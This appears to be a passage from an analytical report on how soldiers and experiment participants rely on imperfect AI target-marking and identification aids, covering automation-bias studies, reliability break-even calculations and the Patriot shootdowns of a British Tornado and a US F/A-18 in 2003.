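Labels can improve a soldier's identification score and still lead to more wrongful engagements. In the invented example, the labels cut the soldier's mistakes at long range from 70 vehicles in 100 to 25. But a soldier who can't identify a vehicle might well hold his fire. Suppose that without labels he would act on only ten of the 100 vehicles and be wrong about two. If the labels persuade him to act on all 100, he will be wrong about 25. An experiment that requires people to name every vehicle cannot detect this change, because it doesn't let them wait.

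In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024), participants sorted targets into enemies and friends with the help of threat assessments on a simulated display. They were cautious about calling a target an enemy when the targets were easy to tell apart, but less cautious when the targets were far away. The researchers concluded that participants trusted the assessments more for distant targets. This suggests that over-trust is a real danger, since participants had more reason to be cautious when they could see less.

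In the tank search, false icons harmed performance most when they appeared over distant objects. Monfort and colleagues suggest that a detector that is not reliable enough at long range should mark only nearby targets and leave soldiers to search for the distant ones. The vehicle study's imperfect labels were useful only far away, which seems to support the opposite advice, but the two tasks put different demands on the soldier. A searcher who ignores the icons can still find some distant tanks, and every icon over a house gives him another small, blurred object to examine. Someone naming a single distant vehicle has no other objects to examine and can see few details, so even a mediocre label may help him.

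### Marks in the wrong place

A mark can also correctly show that a target is present but put it in the wrong place, for instance because the headset displaying the mark is slightly misaligned. In Graybeal, Nguyen and Du Bosq's *Simulating Augmented Reality Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Target Acquisition Tasks* (2019), soldiers searched for a target using marks that were up to four degrees off. The errors slowed the search for distant targets but made little difference for nearby ones.

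Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) describe a larger experiment that added crowds in *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*. They recruited 30 soldiers and analysed the results of 29. Each soldier searched 150 simulated thermal scenes for the only person with a rifle in an arc of people standing between half a metre and 20 metres apart. In each scene, the soldier had 60 seconds to point the sensor at the armed person and press a button. In some scenes, there was no mark. In others, the mark was over the armed person or was one, three or five degrees to the side.

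The table gives the results at the longest of the three ranges.

| Position of the mark | Armed person found in time | Average time saved |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 70.6% | None |
| Over the right person | 99.3% | 21 seconds |
| 1 degree off | 98.6% | 18 seconds |
| 3 degrees off | 94.9% | 13 seconds |
| 5 degrees off | 94.5% | 13 seconds |

Even the worst marks helped a great deal. At 500 metres, a mark that was off by five degrees would have been about 44 metres from the gunman, which in the densest crowds put it over somebody dozens of places away. But the people covered an arc of 60 degrees, and a soldier who expected the mark to be within five degrees of the gunman had to search only ten degrees. At the longest range, soldiers without a mark found the gunman in 39% of the densest scenes and 93% of the sparsest.

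The more precise marks saved more time in a crowd than in an open scene. The team found no clear increase in time saved as the crowd became denser when marks were three or five degrees off, probably because a soldier still had to check many people around each mark.

Soldiers very rarely picked the wrong person. Of 127 failures, 105 were timeouts, which leaves about 22 wrong selections in some 4,350 scenes, or 0.5%. This rate does not estimate how often soldiers would shoot the wrong person, because every scene contained exactly one armed person and the single mark always referred to him. A soldier who found nobody armed beneath the mark therefore knew the armed person was nearby, but in the field a mark may refer to nothing. The experiment also had no bystanders carrying walking sticks or farm tools that could be mistaken for rifles.

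The scoring was also generous, as Graybeal and colleagues acknowledge. A selection counted as correct if it was within 1.35 degrees of the gunman on either side, which is about 12 metres at a range of 500 metres. In a dense crowd, a soldier could have pointed at any of more than 40 people and received full credit. This hardly matters for measuring search time, but a study of wrongful engagements would need to establish which person the soldier meant.

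### Targets without a mark

A mark draws the eye towards one object and away from others. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) studied this with imperfect cues in an augmented-reality headset. People find cued objects quickly, but may follow the cue when it is wrong.

In a test with 115 professional airport screeners, software marked suspected explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags. The screeners missed more knives when the software had put a mark elsewhere in the same bag. Similarly, a drone operator studying a marked truck could miss a child walking out of the house beside it. If the mark on the truck was correct, the detector's test score would not count this as an error.

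A softer highlight than the usual bright box, or one that varies with the detector's confidence, may weaken the effect. Researchers have compared such displays in virtual reality by asking people to judge a camouflaged target while watching for a person at the edge of the view. A softer highlight should leave more attention for the rest of the scene, but it is easier to overlook.

### Telling operators about the errors

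One way to correct people's misjudgments about an aid's reliability is to tell them how reliable it is. Canadian researchers have tried this with three kinds of aid, and it changed how people used each of them.

One experiment tested a device that identifies friendly troops. A soldier points it at someone, and a friendly soldier's transponder replies if it is working. If there is no reply, the device reports "unknown", which may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. In *Trust in and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 people use a simulated version and told half of them how reliable it was. When the reliability changed, the informed half adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than the others. The others had to judge the reliability from experience, which is hard because the device gives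 the same answer for an enemy and for a friend with a failed transponder.

The second aid marked possible mines on sonar images. Designers usually set such detectors to mark almost anything suspicious, because a missed mine can sink a ship. The resulting false alarms can put operators off using them. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had people look for mines without the detector, with it set to a low false alarm rate, and with it set to a high one. They told only some participants about the change in rate. Those who knew trusted the detector more and were more consistent in how readily they called an object a mine, but they were no better at telling mines from other objects. With the high false alarm rate, both groups were worse at telling them apart than they had been with no detector.

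In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson, 2017), 28 soldiers found and identified simulated people in an immersive virtual environment, in both day and night scenes. The detection aid marked people without showing which side they were on, but it was more likely to detect one side than the other. A real detector can acquire this bias if its developers train it on more pictures of enemy soldiers than of friendly ones.

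The marks helped soldiers detect people regardless of which side the aid favoured. Soldiers who knew about the bias also shifted their identifications towards it. If the aid mostly found enemies, they were more inclined to call a marked person an enemy, although the mark meant only that somebody was there.

This shift is reasonable up to a point, and signal detection theory, the mathematics of decisions based on uncertain evidence, gives its ideal size. Let the evidence be the number of times likelier the person's appearance would be if he were an enemy than if he were a friend. A soldier should fire only if this number is greater than:

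(friends ÷ enemies among marked people) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)

Suppose a scene holds equal numbers of friends and enemies, and shooting a friend is ten times as bad as sparing an enemy. With no aid, the evidence must exceed 1 × 10 = 10. If the aid marks 90% of the enemies and 45% of the friends, the marked people include two enemies for every friend, and the required evidence falls to 0.5 × 10 = 5. Reiner and colleagues found that the soldiers adjusted in the right direction but by less than the ideal amount, which is common in such experiments.

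The right adjustment depends on where the soldier is, so habits learned on a training range can be dangerous elsewhere. If a soldier enters a village with 19 civilians for every enemy, and the aid marks civilians at the same rate as friends, the marked people will include 9.5 civilians for every enemy. The required evidence rises to 95, but a soldier who learned to use the aid on the range may still be using 5. An instructor's statement that "the system mostly picks up enemies" would be true on the range but false in the village, where most of the marked people would be civilians.

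### Does an aid begin to help at 70%?

Designers often hear that an aid must be at least 70% reliable, but this threshold is a poor guide to target marking, although it may be sound as an average over many tasks. It comes from reviews, including one by Wickens and Dixon in 2007, that pooled many experiments with imperfect aids. People did worse with an aid than without one when its reliability was below about 70%.

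In a dissertation, *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, Monfort (2017) tested the break-even figure on searches for military vehicles. The break-even reliability depended on the type of error, the range and whether people had to find a vehicle or name its type. It also varied so much with the outcome measured that Monfort found very little consistency between the results. In *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, Xu, Ma and colleagues estimated the break-even reliability at about 55% for recognising types of vehicle. An aid that was right 90% of the time made people clearly faster, and one that was right 70% of the time helped somewhat. An aid that was right half the time slowed people down, but by too little to rule out chance, so the true break-even point for that task could be some way from 55%.

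"70% reliable", like a bare accuracy figure, can refer to precision or to recall. In the tank search, people missed more tanks with icons of imperfect precision than with no icons, while icons with a recall of only 25% did no harm. In the crowd experiment, nearly all the badly placed marks were over the wrong person. By most tests, their reliability would be close to zero, but they still saved soldiers 13 seconds.

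Range and time matter because a mark saves the work of searching but adds the work of checking. Take an operator who is working against the clock and has more marks and more targets than he can get through. Without the aid, he finds one target every s seconds. With it, he checks one mark every c seconds, and a share p of the marks are right, so he finds a target every c ÷ p seconds. The two are equal when:

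p = c ÷ s

The break-even precision is the time it takes to check a mark divided by the time it takes to find a target unaided. The times in this table are invented.

| Conditions | Time to find a target unaided | Time to check a mark | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find, quick to check | 5 seconds | 1 second | 20% |
| Easy to find, slow to check | 5 seconds | 4 seconds | 80% |
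| Hard to find, quick to check | 40 seconds | 4 seconds | 10% |
| Hard to find, slow to check | 40 seconds | 28 seconds | 70% |

Longer range usually increases both search time and checking time, so it can move the break-even point either way. If an operator can zoom in on a distant mark and identify the object in a few seconds, even a detector that is mostly wrong will speed him up. But if the object is still unclear at full zoom, checking may take as long as searching did.

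The formula also assumes that the operator checks every mark properly. The people in the tank search did not, which is one reason even a few false icons left them worse off than having no icons.

The time allowed also affects how much an aid improves accuracy. With no limit, a patient searcher will find most of the targets anyway, so an aid can save him time but cannot improve his accuracy much. With a tight limit, he cannot search everything. In the crowd experiment, soldiers at the longest range took an average of 30 seconds to find an unmarked gunman in the sparsest scenes and 49 seconds in the densest. An accurate mark cut these times to 16 and 21 seconds. A limit of 25 seconds would therefore have given a typical soldier enough time only with the mark.

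But a short time limit also leaves less time to reject false marks. The miss group in the tank search avoided harm by taking longer, and probably would not have avoided it if the scenes had disappeared after five seconds. A short limit can therefore make an aid more useful for finding targets while increasing the danger to everyone else in the scene.

The result of a test therefore depends on which outcome the tester counts. In the third row of the table, targets are hard to find and marks are quick to check. An unaided operator finds 15 targets in ten minutes. With the aid, he checks 150 marks in that time. If half of them are right, he finds 75 targets but also sees 75 false marks, and if he accepts 10% of the false marks, he approves seven or eight wrong attacks. A tester who counted only the targets found would still judge the aid a great success, because its precision of 50% is far above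 the break-even precision of 10%.

The tank search did count wrong selections separately. Accurate icons helped people miss fewer tanks, but icons did not measurably reduce wrong selections at any level of reliability, perhaps because people seldom mistook a house for a tank when working alone. The least reliable icons increased wrong selections considerably, while the most reliable did not. An army that wants to set a minimum reliability for its own detector would have to test the detector with its own crews, at the ranges and speeds at which they will work, and include some scenes where the right decision is to select nothing.

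## Experiments on people given wrong target identifications

In some experiments, people identify a target on their own, then get a different answer from a machine and decide whether to change theirs. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count how often people accept wrong advice. These experiments come closer than the marking experiments to measuring the acceptance rate in the formula for wrongful approvals. The published rates range from about 4% to 67%, partly because the tasks differed and partly because the teams used different denominators.

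### A robot that gave random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) describe two experiments that they presented to participants as drone warfare. Each participant made 12 simulated flights. On each flight, they saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. They could look at the picture for as long as they liked, but nothing in it showed which symbol was correct, so the task tested memory more than target recognition.

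A robot then gave its own answer. It had introduced itself as fallible but able to process such pictures, and had told the participant that the final decision was theirs. It did not actually process the pictures, and it disagreed with the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. The participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants did not learn during the task whether their answers were right.

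| | Students | Adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The paper reports a loss of accuracy of about 20% in both experiments, but the figures in the last row cover only the rounds in which the robot disagreed. In the other half of the rounds, people kept nearly all their answers, so their accuracy barely changed. Averaged over all rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to about 63% among the students and from 65% to about 53% among the online adults.

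Some of the changed answers were improvements, because the robot was sometimes right by luck. To estimate how often the students gave up a right answer, let c be the share of right first answers they changed and w the share of wrong ones. If their first answers were as accurate in these rounds as overall, then:

0.721c + 0.279w = 0.583 (answers changed)

0.721(1 − c) + 0.279w = 0.538 (answers right afterwards)

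This gives c = 0.53 and w = 0.72. The students gave up about half of their right answers and nearly three quarters of their wrong ones, so they still had some sense of when they were wrong.

The online adults' figures are less consistent. By the same calculation, they changed 70% of their right answers and only 62% of their wrong ones, but the paper reports that people in both experiments were less likely to change right answers. The figures and that finding could both be correct only if more than 75% of the online adults' first answers were right in the rounds where the robot disagreed, and the paper mentions no such difference.

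Holbrook and colleagues call the result a strong propensity to over-trust unreliable AI. In hindsight they are right, because the advice deserved no weight, but participants could not know this. The online adults rated the robot's ability at the task as 3.78 out of 5 and their own as 2.85. When a question has two possible answers, it makes sense to change yours if you think the other party is more likely to be right, so the participants' mistake was to overrate the robot.

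The team suggests that people might have concluded that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time. They had little chance of working this out in 12 rounds, because a robot that was right 90% of the time would still disagree with someone who was right 72% of the time in about a third of rounds (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90), or four of the 12 instead of six. An operator who never finds out what the targets really were has the same difficulty.

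Students who were less sure of their answer were more likely to change it when the robot disagreed. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who kept their answer had started with an average confidence of 66, and those who changed it had started at 49. The second group were no surer after changing, with an average confidence of 48. A system that logged only their final answer of "enemy" would not record their doubt.

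People were also more likely to change their answer if they had first said "enemy" rather than "civilian". The odds were about 1.6 times higher in both experiments, and the odds of reversing the decision to fire or withdraw were more than twice as high. Overall reversal rates therefore probably overstate how readily these people would follow wrong advice to attack civilians, although the danger was still considerable.

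The robot's appearance made little difference. The students reacted the same way whether it stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Online, when the machine disagreed with them, people changed 68% to 69% of their answers if it was a talking robot and 65% if it was a plain machine that put its answer in a text box. This similarity makes the result more relevant to military displays, which rarely have faces. But the team stresses that the task was not meant to model real military target identification, and it did not choose any of the participants for military experience.

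### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which about 9,000 adults had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by looking at its features, such as the shape of its tail. The pictures usually showed enough to identify the aircraft correctly. Roughly 1,000 participants came from each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

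Participants began with five practice rounds, which had clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier and five harder, in which the aircraft's features were partly or completely hidden. They had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, depending on the difficulty. After each answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it.

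The researchers varied three things about the advice:

- It came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
- The adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", or was still undergoing it.
- The identification was right or wrong.

These make eight combinations. In a ninth condition, participants received no advice and could not change their answer. The software chose one of the nine conditions at random in each round.

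People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They deferred most to a well-trained human analyst, but if the adviser was still in training, they deferred more to an algorithm than to a person.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects trust in it. They measured each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people with the least background would change their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

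This curve is weaker evidence about over-trust than it first appears, because it counts changes towards right and wrong advice equally. Someone who only corrected mistakes could have the same score as someone who only changed right answers to wrong ones. An appendix to the paper separates the two. Among people with low practice scores, the share of these changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow its advice.

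Many participants also seem not to have learned the task. They averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, when guessing would average 2.5. Following wrong advice is poor evidence of over-trust if the person would otherwise be guessing, because the advice might be better than a guess. Participants who did well in practice changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

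### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the 2022 aircraft survey in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains many of its future officers. They asked 529 cadets on a compulsory course to take part, and 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

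The team measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. In the harder rounds, an entire feature was hidden, so a careful person might have been unable to find the right answer.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 52% | 77% |
| Easier AI rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to follow wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
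| Recorded as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, among rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The 9.0% and 18.2% figures describe essentially the same mistakes. The 9.0% is a share of all 1,592 rounds, but about half of the advice was right and could not have led anyone to a wrong answer. Dividing the public's 143 mistakes by half of the rounds gives 18.0%, and the same calculation for the cadets gives 7.8%. The predicted rates differ slightly from these because the model adjusts for practice score, age, sex, AI background and attitudes to AI.

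By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the cadets' rate is uncertain because it is based on only 20 mistakes. The model's 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

### What the 45% rejection rate probably counts

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. Based on the counts, the 45% figure appears to include many people who never rejected anything.

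According to the paper, the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. There were two possible answers, and the software chose right or wrong advice at random, so the AI should have contradicted people about half the time, however good they were at the task. The expected number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind is:

- Public: 702 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 1,560
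- Cadets: 236 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524

Counting only contradicted rounds would give totals of about 780 and 262. The reported totals of 1,592 and 516 are close to the numbers for all the AI rounds.

The cadets' answers also suggest that the analysis was not limited to contradicted rounds. A first answer that contradicts correct advice must be wrong, so if the analysis had included only contradicted rounds, the 229 rejections would mean that cadets got at least 44% of their first answers wrong, nearly twice their error rate in practice. The time limit and partly hidden features may have made them less accurate, but probably not by that much in the easier rounds.

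The likely explanation is the team's definition of following advice as changing one's answer to match it. Under a simple version of this rule, a participant who correctly answered "enemy" and then got the same answer from the AI would count as having rejected correct advice, because he had nothing to change. The supplement confirms that participants could receive advice that matched their answer. It shows a screen on which someone who has answered "friendly" gets the same answer from a human analyst and can still choose either one.

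The totals fit this explanation. About 796 of the public's 1,592 rounds should have had correct advice, and the paper records 718 of these (90%) as rejections. For the cadets, the figure is 229 of about 258 (89%). This is still an inference, since the paper does not describe such an error, and confirming it would require the round-by-round data.

If the inference is correct, the groups may differ despite their similar percentages. If both were as accurate in their first answers as they had been in practice, about 414 of the public's 718 supposed rejections would have come from people who already had the right answer. That would leave 304 real rejections, or 19% of the AI rounds. For the cadets, the same calculation would remove about 199 of 229, leaving 30, or 6%. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 60% under time pressure, their figure would be about 14%.

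These rough estimates suggest that the cadets may have been better than the public at accepting right advice as well as at resisting wrong advice. The team had predicted this but concluded that the evidence was against it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that even real rejections would not all show distrust of algorithms, because some people may have been confident in their own answer.

### Did training protect the cadets?

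Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training helped them, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about military technology and responsible use of AI, and made humans and machines its theme for the academic year of the survey. Defense One (2026) was less cautious, reporting that this and other efforts "seemed to work". It also described the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, although the advice in the survey came from an algorithm that identified aircraft.

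The most obvious alternative explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. The public scored 52% in practice, barely above chance, while the cadets scored 77%. People who can see that an aircraft's tail is the wrong shape for the algorithm's identification have good reason to ignore it, whatever they have learned about AI.

The model adjusts for practice scores to account for this, and the cadets still had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Someone with a true success rate of 70% will get three or fewer right nearly half the time. Adjusting for such a noisy measure removes only part of the effect of skill, and the rest can look like an effect of attending West Point.

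The cadets' skill also gave them more chances to be misled, because they started with more right answers to abandon. If the practice scores are a fair guide, the public gave up about 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about 10%. On this estimate, the gap between the groups is wider than in the published figures, but the estimate does not show what caused it.

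If lessons about AI were the cause, people who knew more about AI should have resisted wrong advice better. The model showed no detectable link between AI background and resistance to wrong advice. This does not rule out a benefit from training, because AI background was measured with a two-question quiz and people's own reports of their experience. West Point may also teach useful habits that this measure doesn't cover, such as checking a report before acting on it.

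The surveys were also three years apart, which makes them harder to compare. The authors argue that recognising an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and that most people still know little about AI. However, they also attribute some of the cadets' higher AI scores to the spread of AI tools since 2022. By 2025, many people had seen a chatbot make a confident mistake, which might have made civilians warier too, but improvements in the tools might equally have made them more trusting. A civilian group surveyed in 2025 would have helped to separate the effect of West Point from that of the date.

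The groups differed in other ways. Men made up 72% of the cadets and 43% of the public group, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public group came from nine countries. The cadets had volunteered from a course they were taking, and may have paid more attention than people answering a commercial survey.

Wrong answers had no real consequences for either group or for anyone else. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1% of their course marks for finishing the survey. Real danger might make an officer check more carefully or defer to a machine more quickly. The survey also took a median of 12 minutes, so it provides little evidence about how people would perform in the sixth hour of a night shift.

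One result does suggest that the cadets considered how good the adviser was likely to be. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had supposedly had extensive testing, and 4.6% when it was still in training. The public figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (These rates are about half of those in the paper's summary tables, which give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public overall, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

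The cadets reasonably listened more to an adviser described as well tested, but the description was misleading in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. The Air Force's missile detector did well only in its first test and could have misled an officer in the same way.

None of the studies in this section tested training directly, which would mean teaching a randomly chosen half of a group of cadets about the aid's errors and then giving everyone the same wrong identifications. Drawing on case studies of cars, airliners and air defence, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend combining training with changes to design and procedures. They warn that automation bias can cause "otherwise knowledgeable users" to make obvious errors, so teaching people how the technology works may not be enough.

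### Why the reported rates differ so much

The students in the drone experiment changed 58% of their answers when the robot disagreed, while members of the public in the aircraft survey followed wrong advice in 9% of rounds. Much of this sixfold difference disappears when both results are estimated on the same basis, as in the table below. For the students, the table uses the calculation that they gave up 53% of their right answers. For the aircraft survey, it assumes that first answers were as accurate as practice answers.

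| | Students, drone task | Public, aircraft task | Cadets, aircraft task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with machine advice | 19% | 9% | 4% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice | 38% | 18% | 8% |
| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer | 53% | 35% | 10% |
| Wrong before any advice | 28% | 48% | 23% |
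| Wrong at the end, when the advice was wrong | 66% | 66% | 31% |

The last row is closest to the acceptance rate in the formula. An operator who mistakes a lorry for a launcher on his own, and then sees the software make the same mistake, will approve the attack just as surely as one who changes his mind to agree with the software. Psychologists don't count the first case as automation bias, because the software didn't change his answer.

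By that measure, the students and the public did equally badly, but for different reasons. The public were wrong almost half the time before hearing any advice, so wrong advice raised their error rate by only 18 percentage points. The students started with a much lower error rate, 28%, and wrong advice raised it by 38 points.

The remaining difference probably comes largely from the evidence each group had. An aircraft's wings and tail are visible in the picture, so a person who doubts the advice can check it. The students had only a memory of a symbol that had flashed past among seven others, and looking longer at the building could not help them. The robot was also more persistent than the aircraft adviser. If a student stuck to his answer, it repeated its disagreement just before he decided whether to fire.

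Real operators can check the software's label if they have a clear, enlarged picture of the vehicle, but a commander who receives only a location and a label has no more to check it against than the students did.

Participants in both experiments also had to commit to an answer before they heard the advice, a safeguard that many real systems lack. Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before any AI recommendation as one way to reduce over-trust. In a system such as Maven, operators often look at an object because the software has drawn a box around it, so they have no earlier opinion of their own.

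The advice in these experiments was also wrong half the time, much more often than an army would normally accept. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore accept a larger share of the wrong marks from an accurate detector than participants accepted in these experiments.

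Because of these differences, the measured rates can't safely be put straight into the formula, but they do show how much the result depends on the rate chosen. In the invented case with 1,980 false marks, an acceptance rate of 31% would lead to about 614 wrong approvals, and a rate of 66% to about 1,307. The original example assumed 10%, and none of the three groups in the table had a rate that low.

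### Israeli military personnel and strike decisions

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, found the opposite of over-trust. It was published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to the abstract, as reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the team rebuilt the interface of a real AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The system supports decisions about strikes, and the abstract does not describe it as an image detector.

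Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The difference was greatest for strikes that would cause a lot of collateral damage. He reports no evidence of automation bias and argues that legal scholars have too readily assumed that officers will approve whatever a machine suggests. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

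The finding is good evidence that military personnel do not automatically prefer a machine's information to a person's, but much weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's mistakes. In a hypothetical case, officers might approve 80% of strikes based on human intelligence and 65% of otherwise identical strikes based on AI. They would be clearly averse to the algorithm, but they could still approve 65% of its mistakes if they could not tell them from the correct targets.

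The two kinds of experiment do not contradict each other, because Holbrook and colleagues and Kahn and colleagues compared people's answers with the truth, while the Israeli team compared people's reactions to two sources. In the aircraft survey, the cadets followed AI and human advisers at almost the same rate. Comparing only those rates would have shown neither over-trust nor aversion, even though the cadets sometimes followed wrong advice from both.

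In the second Israeli experiment, participants saw more detail about the information behind each recommendation, which eliminated the gap between AI and human sources. The abstract describes the effect as more thoughtful evaluation. This may be right, since an officer who can see that a recommendation rests on one old phone record has a reason to question it. But a higher approval rate is an improvement only if the additional strikes are against lawful targets. A convincing explanation of a wrong identification could make officers more likely to approve it.

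The results are also hard to reconcile with officers' accounts of spending about 20 seconds before approving a person listed by Lavender as a target. A commenter on Schneier's post suggested that participants may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. The circumstances also differ in other ways, such as the pressure to find new targets that some officers in Gaza described. An officer who dislikes taking an algorithm's advice may still follow it if his commander expects him to.

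People may also distrust machines on some questions and rely on them for others. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop*, participants received advice on military ethical dilemmas from a robot or a person. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following it blindly. These are self-reports, however, and people who defer to a machine may not notice it. One participant called the robot "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". That attitude would protect against a machine that recommends an unjustified attack, but not against one that mistakes a civilian lorry for a missile launcher, because the operator would treat the identification as intelligence.

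## The Patriot and USS Vincennes shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar. They classify radar tracks rather than images, so their mistakes are not evidence about the accuracy of image detectors. They matter here because official inquiries into three shootdowns recorded, in varying detail, what the system reported in combat and how the crew responded.

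A radar track gives an object's position, height, speed and course. To find out whose aircraft it is, both systems also send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which the aircraft's transponder answers automatically. As with the soldiers' device in the Canadian experiment, the lack of a reply does not prove that the object is hostile.

### The British Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the main job of Patriot batteries was to shoot down ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a US battery fired on a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

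The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado had just begun its descent, and its flight path met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight towards them, and they had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

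The battery's IFF query got no reply. The software already treated a missing reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the lack of a reply was not separate evidence for the classification, though it seemed to confirm it. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had tested the transponder before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.

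The crew had few other ways to check:

- They could have sent a query in Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. If the whole transponder had lost power, though, a Mode 1 query would presumably have failed too.
- They could have asked other units what they saw. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.
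- They could have waited. The board thought that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but a crew that waited for a real missile to turn away might have died.

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on recognising false alarms. The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, and listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot and how the Army used it, and the other three were the transponder, the air routes and misleading instructions to aircrew.

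Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the shootdown, although other safeguards might have prevented it. The defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that the shootdown had no single cause. The board's evidence fits his view better, because the board found that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement.

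### The US Navy F/A-18

Later in the war, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less information is public about this case than about the Tornado shootdown. The main source is a report summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. According to the summary, Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as the anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as the ballistic missile.

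The full report is secret, and the summary does not explain why the software made this mistake or how long the crew had. It says there was often too little data to establish exact causes. The crew probably had little time, since Army guidance from 2002, quoted by Kahn and colleagues in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describes the time for decisions about ballistic missiles as "very limited".

A track from another radar might have exposed the error, because a jet and a ballistic missile fly very differently. But the Defense Science Board found that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar aircraft were far from routinely sharing and matching their tracks. It also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

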